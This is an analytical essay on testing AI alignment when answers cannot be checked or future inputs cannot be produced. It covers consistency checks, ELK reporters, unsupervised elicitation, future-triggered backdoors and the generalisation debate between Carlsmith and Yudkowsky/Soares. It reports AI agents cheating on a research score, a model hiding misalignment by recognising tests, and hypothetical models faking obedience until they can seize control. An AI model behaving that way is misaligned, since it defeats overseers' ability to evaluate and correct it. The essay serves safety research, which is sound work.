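Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported soon after OpenAI's release that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena counted 290 results with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, while the Lean code covers only one of its corollaries.

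An expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but not always. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Still, people can read 5,600 lines if they have to, and they don't need to follow the proof.

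A power-grid plan has no equivalent of the Lean kernel. Whether a proof is correct depends only on the text and the rules of logic, but whether a plan works depends on what happens when people carry it out. Engineers can prove that the voltage stays within safe limits according to a set of equations. But a plan can pass every formal check and still fail if the equations leave out something that affects the grid, such as how operators will behave in a storm, and engineers can't prove that nothing has been left out.

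### Answers that contradict each other

We can detect some errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Since a team can't win without surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, although we can't tell which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. The tester chooses a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever P holds of the inputs, Q must hold of the true answers:

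P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ), where yᵢ is the true answer to xᵢ.

The tester then finds inputs for which P holds and gives them to the model. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. In the World Cup example, P is "the first event can't happen without the second" and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second".

Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where programs had long played better than any human. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect who should win, so the rating should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%). Letting the program search eight times as much made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

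Deliberately searching for failures worked better than random sampling, as it did with Redwood's classifier. With a stronger setting of Leela, rating changes above 0.5 occurred in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions found by an algorithm that altered them to make the ratings less consistent.

The team also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions whose answers nobody would be able to check for years. The table gives the share of cases in which the models broke a rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the team told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together.

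| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Totals never fall over time, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Probabilities obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

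The special instruction nearly eliminated the first kind of error but didn't reduce the others. The apparent increases in the other kinds amount to about five questions each, so they may be due to chance. Training a model to pass one consistency check may not make it more consistent in general.

In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Few lawyers would defend that pattern, even if they disagree about who should get bail.

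These language models are now several generations old, so their failure rates are only of historical interest, but the logic of the test hasn't changed. A violation proves that the model made an error, provided the rule is sound. If a rewording slightly changes the meaning of a question, for example, a violation could be a false alarm.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one, because a system can be perfectly consistent and still useless. A forecaster that answers "50%" to every question obeys Bayes' rule and gives the same answer to every rewording, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%. A chess program that rates every position as a draw would pass all of the team's chess tests.

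Consistency checks might still catch a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two nearly identical plans for the vault, one of which leaves visible signs of tampering. A simulator would report tampering in only that one, and reviewers might notice the discrepancy. But another reporter could give whatever answers pass every check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because several consistent stories usually fit the same evidence. They admit their argument is far from conclusive. Keeping a false story consistent across many randomly chosen plans might take more computation than answering truthfully.

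### Better checkers and the models that imitate them

In one of ARC's proposals, reviewers get help from a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the resulting videos. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator knows what happened and labels the video correctly, but a reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer.

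A reporter that simulates a tireless observer checking all 100 weaknesses would still fit every label. It would fail only when the AI system exploited a weakness no person could have thought of.

AI assistants could help people check some answers they can't check alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. In iterated amplification, assistants divide a hard question into smaller ones until a person can answer each of them. With this help, reviewers could evaluate parts of a grid plan they would otherwise have to take on trust. Each newly checkable answer can expose a model that imitates less capable reviewers.

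Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such methods work as intended, and still find a reporter that would defeat them. This reporter simulates the best understanding that people and their assistants can reach with the resources available, so it agrees with every label they can produce. It gives wrong answers only where the predictor has learned something that they haven't.

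That could happen because training a network sometimes takes fewer resources than acquiring the same knowledge by doing science. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train. Biologists would then have accurate predictions without understanding the basis for them.

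This objection depends on the budget and on which plans the model produces. ARC is looking for a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the system, and a developer willing to spend many times more on explanations might be able to close the gap. If assisted reviewers can correctly judge every plan the model produces, a model that simulates those reviewers gives the same answers as an honest one.

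Developers shouldn't count on staying within that range, because searching for highly rated plans tends to find the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers overrate one plan in 10,000 so badly that it looks better than any good plan. A search through a million plans would find about 100 of these and choose one. Better checkers help only if they reduce the rate of such errors faster than the search grows. Christiano doubts that debate or amplification would be enough without some other method.

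### Training with easy, weak or missing labels

Developers can also accept that they can't check the hard answers and try to train a model that gets them right anyway. There are three main approaches:

- **Easy-to-hard generalisation** trains a model on questions that people can answer and then uses it on harder ones. ARC's plan for training the reporter on simple cases is an example.
- **Weak-to-strong training** has a capable model learn from the labels of a less capable one, which plays the part of a human supervisor.
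- **Unsupervised elicitation** uses no outside labels and looks for a concept that the model already has.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, published a method of the third kind in 2025, called Internal Coherence Maximization. It uses consistency as a training signal. The algorithm looks for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score on

α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions),

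where α sets the balance between the two parts. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and adds others one at a time, giving each the label that the model finds most likely. It changes labels that contradict each other, such as "true" for two different answers to the same sum. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck. Developers then train the model on the finished labels.

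On tests of arithmetic reasoning and common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. In another test, the model read two blog posts and judged which was more likely to be by a man. It got about 80% right, again as good as training on the correct labels, while human judges got 60%.

The method can find only concepts that are already salient in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem was unrelated to that rule.

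The method could also find a coherent set of labels for the wrong concept. Labels can be predictable from one another whether they track what is true or what most people believe. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods for this risk, and none did well reliably.

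In one experiment, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, after the team had added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. In another experiment, the methods labelled political statements from a fact-checking website. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was true, all but one group of methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

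The team also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples that were all or nearly all safe, as they would be in practice. Only the easy-to-hard method scored above 0.75 on the same kind of ranking score as in the tampering tests, where guessing gets 0.5. This method, which had learned to tell true statements from false ones by comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

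A last test mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would have had high confidence on the arithmetic and low confidence on the opinions, but every method had about the same confidence on both. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to which of a model's uncheckable answers to trust. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better.

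Weak-to-strong experiments measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose a teacher gets 60% of answers right, and its student would get 90% right if trained on correct labels. If the student gets 81% right when trained on the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 70% of the 30-point gap.

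Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compares human researchers with AI agents on this measure. Two human researchers spent seven days improving the most promising known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and recovered 97% in five more days, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Claude achieves 97% success rate in automated AI alignment research*. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on other tasks, it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains disappeared in production. Anthropic also found that the agents had cheated on the score in ways it hadn't anticipated.

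All of these results come from tasks whose answers the researchers already knew. The bloggers had stated their own gender, and the fact-checking website had already rated the political statements. Researchers also need an answer key to calculate the performance gap recovered, because they have to measure the accuracy of both the student and the teacher. They hide the correct answers during training, then use them to score the test.

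Failure on such a task shows that a method can learn the wrong concept, as many methods did when a character's opinion pointed to the wrong solution. If a method succeeds, it has found the right concept where people could check, but that success may not transfer to questions that nobody can answer. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method meant to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Without an answer key for those cases, its developers might not learn that it had failed until it had missed something catastrophic.

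## When the input cannot be produced yet

If an input cannot be produced yet, testers cannot get the model's response to it, even if anyone could judge that response. This differs from a question whose answer nobody can check, because testers can still ask that question and study the reply.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the purest case in the 1940s, using an invented colour called "grue". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) defines an object as grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so if the chosen time is the start of 2030, every one has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same examples, and they differ only about emeralds that nobody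 examines before 2030.

Those emeralds already exist underground. But if a miner digs one up today to check its colour, it will have been observed before 2030, so it should be green under both rules and is no longer a divergence input.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using training pictures whose top-left pixel is always red. One rule that fits the training data is "cat or dog". Another gives the same answers when the pixel is red and swaps them when it is yellow. A tester can tell these rules apart by painting the pixel yellow. Similarly, to test how a model would behave in 2030, a tester can change the clock if the model reads the date from one. But if the model works out the date from the news, the tester needs news from 2030, which does not exist yet.

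### A million tests that leave the odds alone

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test on the odds between two candidate concepts:

odds after = odds before × P(result if the first is right) / P(result if the second is right).

Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that a model learned the intended concept rather than one that switches in 2030. Both concepts predict the same result on any test before 2030, so each test multiplies the odds by 1. After a million such tests, the odds are still 9 to 1.

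A single observation from 2030 would change the odds far more. If the observer misjudges 1% of cases, a result that fits the intended concept multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, raising them to 891 to 1. A result that fits the switching concept divides the odds by 99, lowering them to 1 to 11.

The million tests do eliminate other candidates, but this can be misleading. Suppose the developers begin with a 45% probability for the intended concept, 5% for the switching one and 50% for mistakes that testing would expose. If the model passes every test, those mistakes are ruled out, and the probabilities rise to 90% for the intended concept and 10% for the switching one. The developers should then be twice as worried about the switch, even though they are right to be twice as confident in the intended concept.

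The choice between the two therefore depends on the prior, the probabilities that the developers assigned before testing. In the emerald case the prior is a view about nature, but for a trained model it is a view about what training tends to produce, which developers can study by training other models. For example, the bracket experiment showed how often small transformers learned to count brackets instead of checking that they nest, and anyone about to train another could base a prior on those figures. But the researchers could get those figures only because they could write strings on which the two rules differ. When nobody can test a difference, developers have to use figures from another difference that seems similar and can be tested.

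### What simplicity can add

Most people's first reaction to grue is that green is simpler. One way to make this precise is to halve a rule's prior probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. *Law without law* (2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, also gives simpler regularities more weight in discussing a rule that reverses after a very large number of steps.

The penalty for a switch on some unspecified day is much smaller than the penalty for a switch on a particular day. Picking out one day in a century takes about 15 bits, so a switch on that day starts at odds of more than 30,000 to 1 against. But a century has about 36,500 days, each with its own switching rule, and the probabilities of those rules add up. The odds against a switch at some point in the century therefore depend mainly on the number of bits needed to encode the instruction "and then reverse the answer",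 which may be small.

Goodman's deeper objection was that which concept seems simpler depends on the words you start with. Define "bleen" as the opposite of grue, blue before 2030 and green afterwards. People who grew up with those two words would have to define green as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", and they would find green the complicated one. Scorzato shows that anyone can do something similar with a whole theory, by bundling all its assumptions into a single symbol, Ξ, and writing the theory as Ξ = 0. He proposes comparing only formulations built from quantities that people can measure directly, with an ordinary margin of error, which generally rules out Ξ. He acknowledges that no solution has won wide acceptance in 70 years.

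Goodman himself settled for entrenchment, the fact that people already use "green" to classify things and justify predictions. This habit might be an accident of history, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out, and a neural network need not share it.

Aaronson and colleagues measure simplicity by counting features. The green rule needs to know only whether a stone is an emerald, while the grue rule also needs the time. Their theorem covers rules that use at most k of n available features. Let d measure how flexible such rules are (their VC dimension) and let ε be the error rate that the developers will tolerate. Ignoring some logarithmic factors, it takes about

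(d + k log n) / ε

training examples to ensure, with high probability, that every such rule fitting all of them is wrong on at most a share ε of new inputs. The new inputs may look nothing like the old ones, on one condition. They must have the same distribution as the training data on every feature that either the true rule or the learned rule uses.

That condition is hard to check. Suppose the right answer is always the value of feature x₁, and feature x₂ happens to be 0 throughout training. A model that learns "x₁, reversed when x₂ is 1" fits every example. If x₂ is 1 in every later input, the model is always wrong, even though x₁ behaves as it did before. To use the theorem for a model that will run in 2030, the developers would have to know that its rule ignores the date and anything else that stayed constant in training but will change by then. They can't learn this from test scores,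 because those features were constant in the tests too.

Simplicity can also favour the wrong concept. *The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015) dismisses Goodman's riddle but mentions that a similar rule, green until a certain date and red afterwards, works for autumn leaves. Someone who had seen trees only between May and August would do worse with the simpler rule that leaves stay green. The scheduling program's leap-year rule is also simpler than the real calendar. A preference for simple rules helps developers only when the concept they want is the simple one. Otherwise, the 9 to 1 may favour its rival.

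### Safe to test, but out of reach

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith lists "limits on data access" among the obstacles to predicting how an AI system will behave. Developers might like to know what their model would do if someone had cured cancer, invented nanotechnology or factored RSA-2048, or if the model became much more intelligent. They can't create those conditions, even though testing the model in them might be perfectly safe.

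A program that recommends cancer treatments may have learned "recommend whatever will help this patient most" or "recommend what oncologists recommended up to 2026". Until a cure arrives, the two rules could lead to the same recommendation for every patient. A tester can type "a cure for cancer now exists" into the program today, but that sentence only stands in for the real input, which would include the drug's name, its trial results and a patient who had already taken it.

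Some inputs can be produced, but only in small numbers. Carlsmith mentions tasks that take many months or need extremely expensive infrastructure. Developers might be able to run a few of these, which could be enough to reveal a difference but not enough to train it away.

He distinguishes this from the problem that worries him most, "generalization without room for mistakes". A real opportunity to seize control from people also cannot be tested in advance, but for a different reason. The test would give the model that opportunity, and a model that failed might prevent a second test. Both problems get worse as models become more capable, because more situations offer them dangerous options and fewer are safe to test.

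### Simulated futures

One stand-in for such an input is an invented future. Testers write news reports dated 2031, or build a mock laboratory in which the cure already exists, and observe what the model does.

The model may recognise that a simulated input is fake. Carlsmith says that situations created by large technological advances may be much harder to fake than to recognise as fake, even if the tester and the model are equally capable. RSA-2048 is an extreme example, since a model shown two invented factors can multiply them and see that the product is wrong. A model that knows enough chemistry might also detect an invented cancer drug. Carlsmith also imagines testers directly altering the model's internal picture of the world, which would be closer to inducing a hallucination than to staging a fake situation.

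Models are already good at recognizing ordinary tests. OpenAI's deployment simulation largely avoided this problem by replaying real conversations, but replaying doesn't help with conversations from 2031, which haven't happened yet.

Good behaviour in an invented future scenario is hard to interpret. The model may have learned the intended concept, it may have recognised that the scenario was fake and behaved as it does in any test, or the scenario may have lacked whatever detail would have triggered bad behaviour. Bad behaviour is more informative, although a model that takes the scenario for fiction may just be playing a role.

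Developers could go further and train on staged scenarios. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes including decisions such as whether to evade human control, or how to run the world if given the chance. It also warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

### Time splits

The other kind of stand-in is a time split, in which developers train a model only on data from before some past date, then test it on what happened next. For example, they can have a model that has seen nothing later than 2016 forecast Japan's population in 2026, then check the forecast against the actual figure.

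In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues built language models that misbehave only after a future event, so that researchers could study them. The models had backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only on a particular trigger, and the trigger was a news headline from after the model's training cut-off. Someone planting a backdoor might want such a trigger because training and safety tests mostly use past events, so the behaviour would stay hidden until release.

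Price and colleagues first found that language models could tell past events from future ones. Probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) separated the two with 90% accuracy. The backdoors then worked as planned. Standard safety training, on examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, removed them effectively but did not work well on backdoors with simpler triggers. This gap was smaller in the larger model they tested. They took the results as initial evidence that standard safety measures are enough against backdoors triggered by future events in models of modest size.

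An imprecise trigger may be part of the explanation. If a backdoor mistook past headlines for future ones 10% of the time, 30 ordinary headlines would have a 96% chance of setting it off at least once, and training could then correct it. Ordinary headlines would never set off the backdoor in a model that recognised future ones without error. Christiano's RSA-2048 model would not be set off by accident either, since no wrong pair of numbers is close enough to be mistaken for the factors. The 2024 result is therefore reassuring about imprecise triggers in the models of that time, but it is much weaker evidence about a newer model that may distinguish past from future more accurately.

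Time splits cannot detect a concept that switches at a future date, as in Goodman's example. The first split would detect a switch at the end of the model's own training data, but a concept that switches in 2030 will pass every split run before then. Time splits also test a concept only on events that have happened, which since 2016 include a pandemic but not a cure for cancer.

The developers also test a different model from the one they release. The tested model has a 2016 cut-off and the released one has a 2026 cut-off, so they are testing their training method, and they have few independent trials of it. Suppose they train six models, with cut-offs at the end of each year from 2019 to 2024, and all six behave well on the following year's news. Even if the next year were a random draw from years like those, six clean results would be compatible with a failure chance as high as 39% (the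 95% upper bound, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05). Testing a million headlines per year wouldn't help much, since there would still be only six years. Later facts can also leak into the training data, for instance through a web page that was edited after the date it carries.

### The dispute over transfer

If neither kind of stand-in shows which concept the model learned, developers have to rely on transfer. People who have thought hard about this disagree about how much to trust it.

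Taylor would prefer designs that don't need it. Christiano explains his doubts in Arbital's *Learning and logic*, where he considers a model that judges whether logical sentences are true. Developers can train it only on sentences simple enough to check, and must then trust it on sentences too complex to check. He finds it plausible that this would work for a simple function such as multiplication. But estimating whether an arbitrary sentence is true draws on many abilities, and the estimator would be extremely messy. He would be "completely unsurprised" if many models that did well on easy sentences behaved pathologically on hard ones.

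Carlsmith starts with cases where people do predict untested behaviour. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if he could, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. A model also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable input.

In his more detailed example, a model has never dealt with a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout its training, pressing a button would give it more computing power and make almost any task easier, but the developers train it not to press the button. They want to know whether it will press the button when it meets its first Dolphins fan. They can keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then check that the model leaves the button alone the first time it meets each group.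 If it passes, there is no special reason to expect anything different with Dolphins fans.

This is convincing, but only partly because of the held-out groups. Even if the developers held out the fans of all 31 other teams in the league and saw no failures, the same calculation as for the six years would give an upper bound of about 9% for the next group. People would still put the real risk lower, because they already believe that a person's favourite team has nothing to do with pressing the button. In the terms used by Aaronson and colleagues, we assume that the learned rule doesn't use that feature. Trust in Bob has a similar basis, since many people much like him have had the chance to kill a friend and very few have done it. No comparable record exists for a new kind of AI system with a real opportunity to take power.

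Carlsmith doesn't claim that the step to dangerous inputs is as easy as the step to Dolphins fans. His argument assumes that the model already follows instructions wherever developers can safely test it, and that it isn't faking. A model that was faking, and waiting for its chance, would also leave the button alone with Jets fans. He considers faking the hardest part of the problem. Even without it, he says, having real power could bring out something in the model that no safe test did.

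Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think this difference is decisive. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a different Bob, a co-worker whom someone is considering making dictator of the country. Making him mock dictator of a town first wouldn't be a good test, because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away. He therefore never faces the choice that matters, whether to order the army to intimidate parliament.

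They also reject the idea that developers could fool a weaker model into believing it had real power. They argue that a model fooled by fake weapons is less capable than one that will find real ones, and that being told about a weapon differs from building it and understanding it in detail. Any conclusion about the later model depends on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody will have tested that theory under the conditions where it has to hold. Soares had earlier predicted, in *A central AI alignment problem*, that once AI systems start to work well far outside their training, their abilities will carry over without their alignment.

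To show how good evidence can mislead, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that aliens made humanity an offer before anyone had discovered Newton's mechanics. Completing an interstellar delivery would bring great wealth, and failing would bring destruction. Scientists then discover Newton's mechanics and argue that they should now be allowed to send the delivery. The theory has made a great many successful predictions and fails to explain only a few small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. The delivery fails because the theory breaks down near the speed of light.

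In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith replies that this kind of reasoning shows that generalisation will be imperfect, not that it will be catastrophic. He imagines one model that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The two models will behave differently in some cases. But two honest people, Bob and Sally, would also disagree about some far-fetched cases, and nobody concludes from this that Bob will lie in the next unusual situation. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they often recognise cats well enough in new kinds of photograph. He adds that modern models learn human concepts such as honesty from human text very early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the models do. Language models may therefore have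 inherited some of Goodman's entrenchment.

Much of the disagreement is about how different a model's new situations must be from those it has already been trained or tested in. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to proceed in smaller steps. They could raise a model's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, test it again at the new level, and only then give it more power. That way, the model and its opportunities would at least not change at the same time. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems with strange, poorly understood motives.

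The grue example shows that tests on which the candidates agree can't rule out a catastrophic switch, but it gives no reason to think that training will produce one. Carlsmith is right that an argument for near-certain disaster needs such a reason, but passing safe tests doesn't give us reason to think that training won't produce a switch, as Yudkowsky and Soares rightly point out.

### Evidence that would move each side

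Christiano proposed an experiment to test a small version of the question. Developers train a language model to answer questions about French text honestly where they can check the answers, then see whether it stays honest about something they left out, such as the author's tone. In the discussion of *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one sceptic put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The participants agreed that a negative result would count against the hope that honesty transfers by itself, but not against the separate hope that AI assistants can help people check more answers directly. Christiano's larger aim is a model whose answers reflect everything it knows, and a positive result would have to be very good to meet it.

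Carlsmith's argument from Dolphins fans would lose most of its force if, in rehearsal, models that had behaved well with nine held-out groups regularly went wrong with the tenth. He would also like to see an argument that a slight change in the concepts that keep a model obedient probably leads to a catastrophic grab for power. That argument would have to be compatible with how well current models already generalise. He also notes that no one had yet seen a model scheme because it wanted a world that people would find worthless. Clear cases of such scheming would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

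It is harder to say what would reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise their book over its evidence. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a response to that criticism, restates the case that there is nothing suitable to test alignment on. More tests of the usual kind that find no problem shouldn't persuade anyone who accepts this argument, for the same reason that a million green emeralds don't count against the hypothesis that emeralds are grue.

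Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories. A theory of AI cognition could earn some of that trust by predicting, before each new model existed, how its behaviour would change with its abilities, including changes that nobody would have guessed from the previous model's test scores. It would also have to explain small anomalies. In their story, a regulator who is brave enough refuses to permit the delivery until someone can explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

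## Looking inside the model instead of at its answers

Two candidate concepts may be computed differently even if they give the same answers on every input that testers can produce and check. Christiano's RSA-2048 model has to detect the number's two factors somehow, for instance by multiplying numbers in the prompt and comparing the product with the published 617 digits. A well-behaved model doesn't need that step, so an inspector who found it would have good reason to worry, even without being able to factor the number.

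Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, similarly argues for looking inside a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model needs some way to work out the year, and it may already be doing so.

### The mouth or the letters

Suppose that a HappyFaces network, near the end of its calculation, holds two numbers. The number m is 1 for a smile and −1 otherwise, and t is 1 for the word HAPPY and −1 for SAD. The network answers "happy" if this score is positive:

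0.1m + 2t.

A second network uses 2m + 0.1t instead. In the labelled pictures m and t always match, so both networks give the same answers with the same confidence, scoring every smiling face 2.1 and every other face −2.1.

Testers can look inside the network with a probe, the kind of simple classifier that Price and colleagues used to separate past events from future ones. To look for the smile, they record the network's activations on many pictures, label each picture by whether the person is smiling, and train the probe to predict that label from the activations. They need to choose the pictures carefully, because on the original training set a probe meant to find the smile could succeed by finding the letters. Pictures of faces without words and of words without faces avoid this problem.

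Probes would find both m and t in both networks, so they couldn't tell the networks apart. A probe shows that information is present, not that the output depends on it. If a probe fails to find the mouth, that is some evidence that the later layers don't use it, but the network may store it in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

An intervention directly tests whether the network's answer depends on one of the two numbers. Testers run the network on an ordinary smiling face marked HAPPY, pause it, reverse that number and let it finish.

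| Change to the activations | Score from 0.1m + 2t | Score from 2m + 0.1t |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1, happy | 2.1, happy |
| Reverse the letters | −1.9, sad | 1.9, happy |
| Reverse the mouth | 1.9, happy | −1.9, sad |

The first network depends mostly on the letters and the second mostly on the mouth. The testers learned this from a picture on which the two concepts agree.

Real networks rarely represent a concept with a single number, so testers usually estimate a direction by averaging the activations for many pictures of the word HAPPY and subtracting the average for SAD. If they used the labelled faces to do this, the direction would include the smile as well. Altering the activations may also produce a state that no real picture could. For HappyFaces, testers can check for both errors by making a mixed picture and comparing the results, but they can't do this for a model that will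 read the news in 2030, because that news doesn't exist yet.

A language model might have learned "behave well" or only "behave well during tests", and a test that the model can recognise as one can't separate the two. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

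The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests, so the rate could be higher if that awareness were fully removed. The subtraction may also have disturbed something else, in which case part of the 8% is a side effect. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help separate any such side effect from the effect of reduced awareness.

### Describing an input that nobody can write

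In ordinary adversarial training, an attacker must supply an input on which the model fails, and developers then train the model on that input. Christiano proposed letting the attacker instead supply a *pseudo-input*, a description of a class of inputs, such as "a prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The approach is called relaxed adversarial training because describing such a prompt is much easier than writing it.

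Christiano required that a good model be able to avoid misbehaving on every permitted description without too much difficulty, and that an attacker be able to find a description on which a bad model misbehaves, if there is one. The first requirement excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". No model could be safe on those inputs, because the description assumes the failure.

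Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, replaced this strict rule about permitted descriptions with probabilities. If α is a description and x is an input from deployment, then

P(unacceptable behaviour) ≈ max over α of [P(α holds for x) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that α holds for x)].

"Unacceptable" doesn't include honest mistakes. Here is the calculation with some invented numbers:

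| Description α | Chance that it holds | Chance of unacceptable behaviour if it holds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in a billion | 90% | 0.9 in a billion |
| The prompt contains news from 2030 or later | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The user asks for medical advice | 5% | 1 in a million | 1 in 20 million |

The estimated risk is the largest product, one in 10,000. The factors almost guarantee a failure but contribute the least because they are rare. That would change if someone who had the factors wanted to cause harm, so the first column has to allow for attackers as well as ordinary users.

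If the probabilities are exact, the formula can't overstate the risk, because each product counts only the failures that fit one description. But it can greatly understate the risk. Suppose a model has 1,000 unrelated triggers, each of which causes a failure in one query per million. The total risk is about one in 1,000, but a description of any single trigger gives an estimate of only one in a million. The description "any input" covers every failure, but then the second factor is the risk that the developers were trying to estimate.

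In Hubinger's proposal, an amplified version of the model (the model with extra help, including from people) estimates both factors. For the first factor, this overseer needs a forecast of what users will send. Replayed conversations would help it forecast medical questions but not questions about news from 2030.

The second factor is harder, since the overseer can't sample prompts that nobody can write. It has to inspect the model, find whatever detects the trigger, and work out what the model does after detecting it. Hubinger's reason for hope is that the overseer is a stronger version of the same model, so it should recognise any trigger that the model recognises. It can also ignore descriptions that the model can't recognise, because those can't affect the model's behaviour.

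Developers would then add the product to the model's training penalty. This is circular, because an untrustworthy model may make an untrustworthy overseer. Hubinger suggests using an older version of the model that the developers already trust. If the overseer finds a problem, they can search the saved versions for the point where it began and retrain from just before then. By halving the search range each time, they could find that point among 1,000 versions in about ten checks.

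The method still depends on an overseer that can judge what a model would do on inputs nobody has. One of Hubinger's examples was a prompt containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew in 2019 whether a proof existed, so a developer would have had to rely on the overseer's estimate.

### Attacking the activations

*Latent adversarial training* avoids the need for a description by letting the attacker change the model's activations. To set off the RSA-2048 model, the attacker would only need to change the activations in a way that has the same effect as finding the factors.

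Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested whether this removes failures that developers don't know about. Let f be the model's early layers and g its later ones, so that its answer to input x is g(f(x)). If y is the right answer and L measures how wrong the model is, training minimises

Σ max L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

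where the sum is over the training examples and the maximum is over all changes δ up to a chosen size ε. For each example, the computer searches for the small change to the activations that does the most damage, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input instead, using g(f(x + δ)).

Developers can't tell from this which concept is right. In HappyFaces, the label stays "happy" whatever the attacker does to the activations. If ε were large enough to reverse the mouth, the network would learn to ignore a real change of expression.

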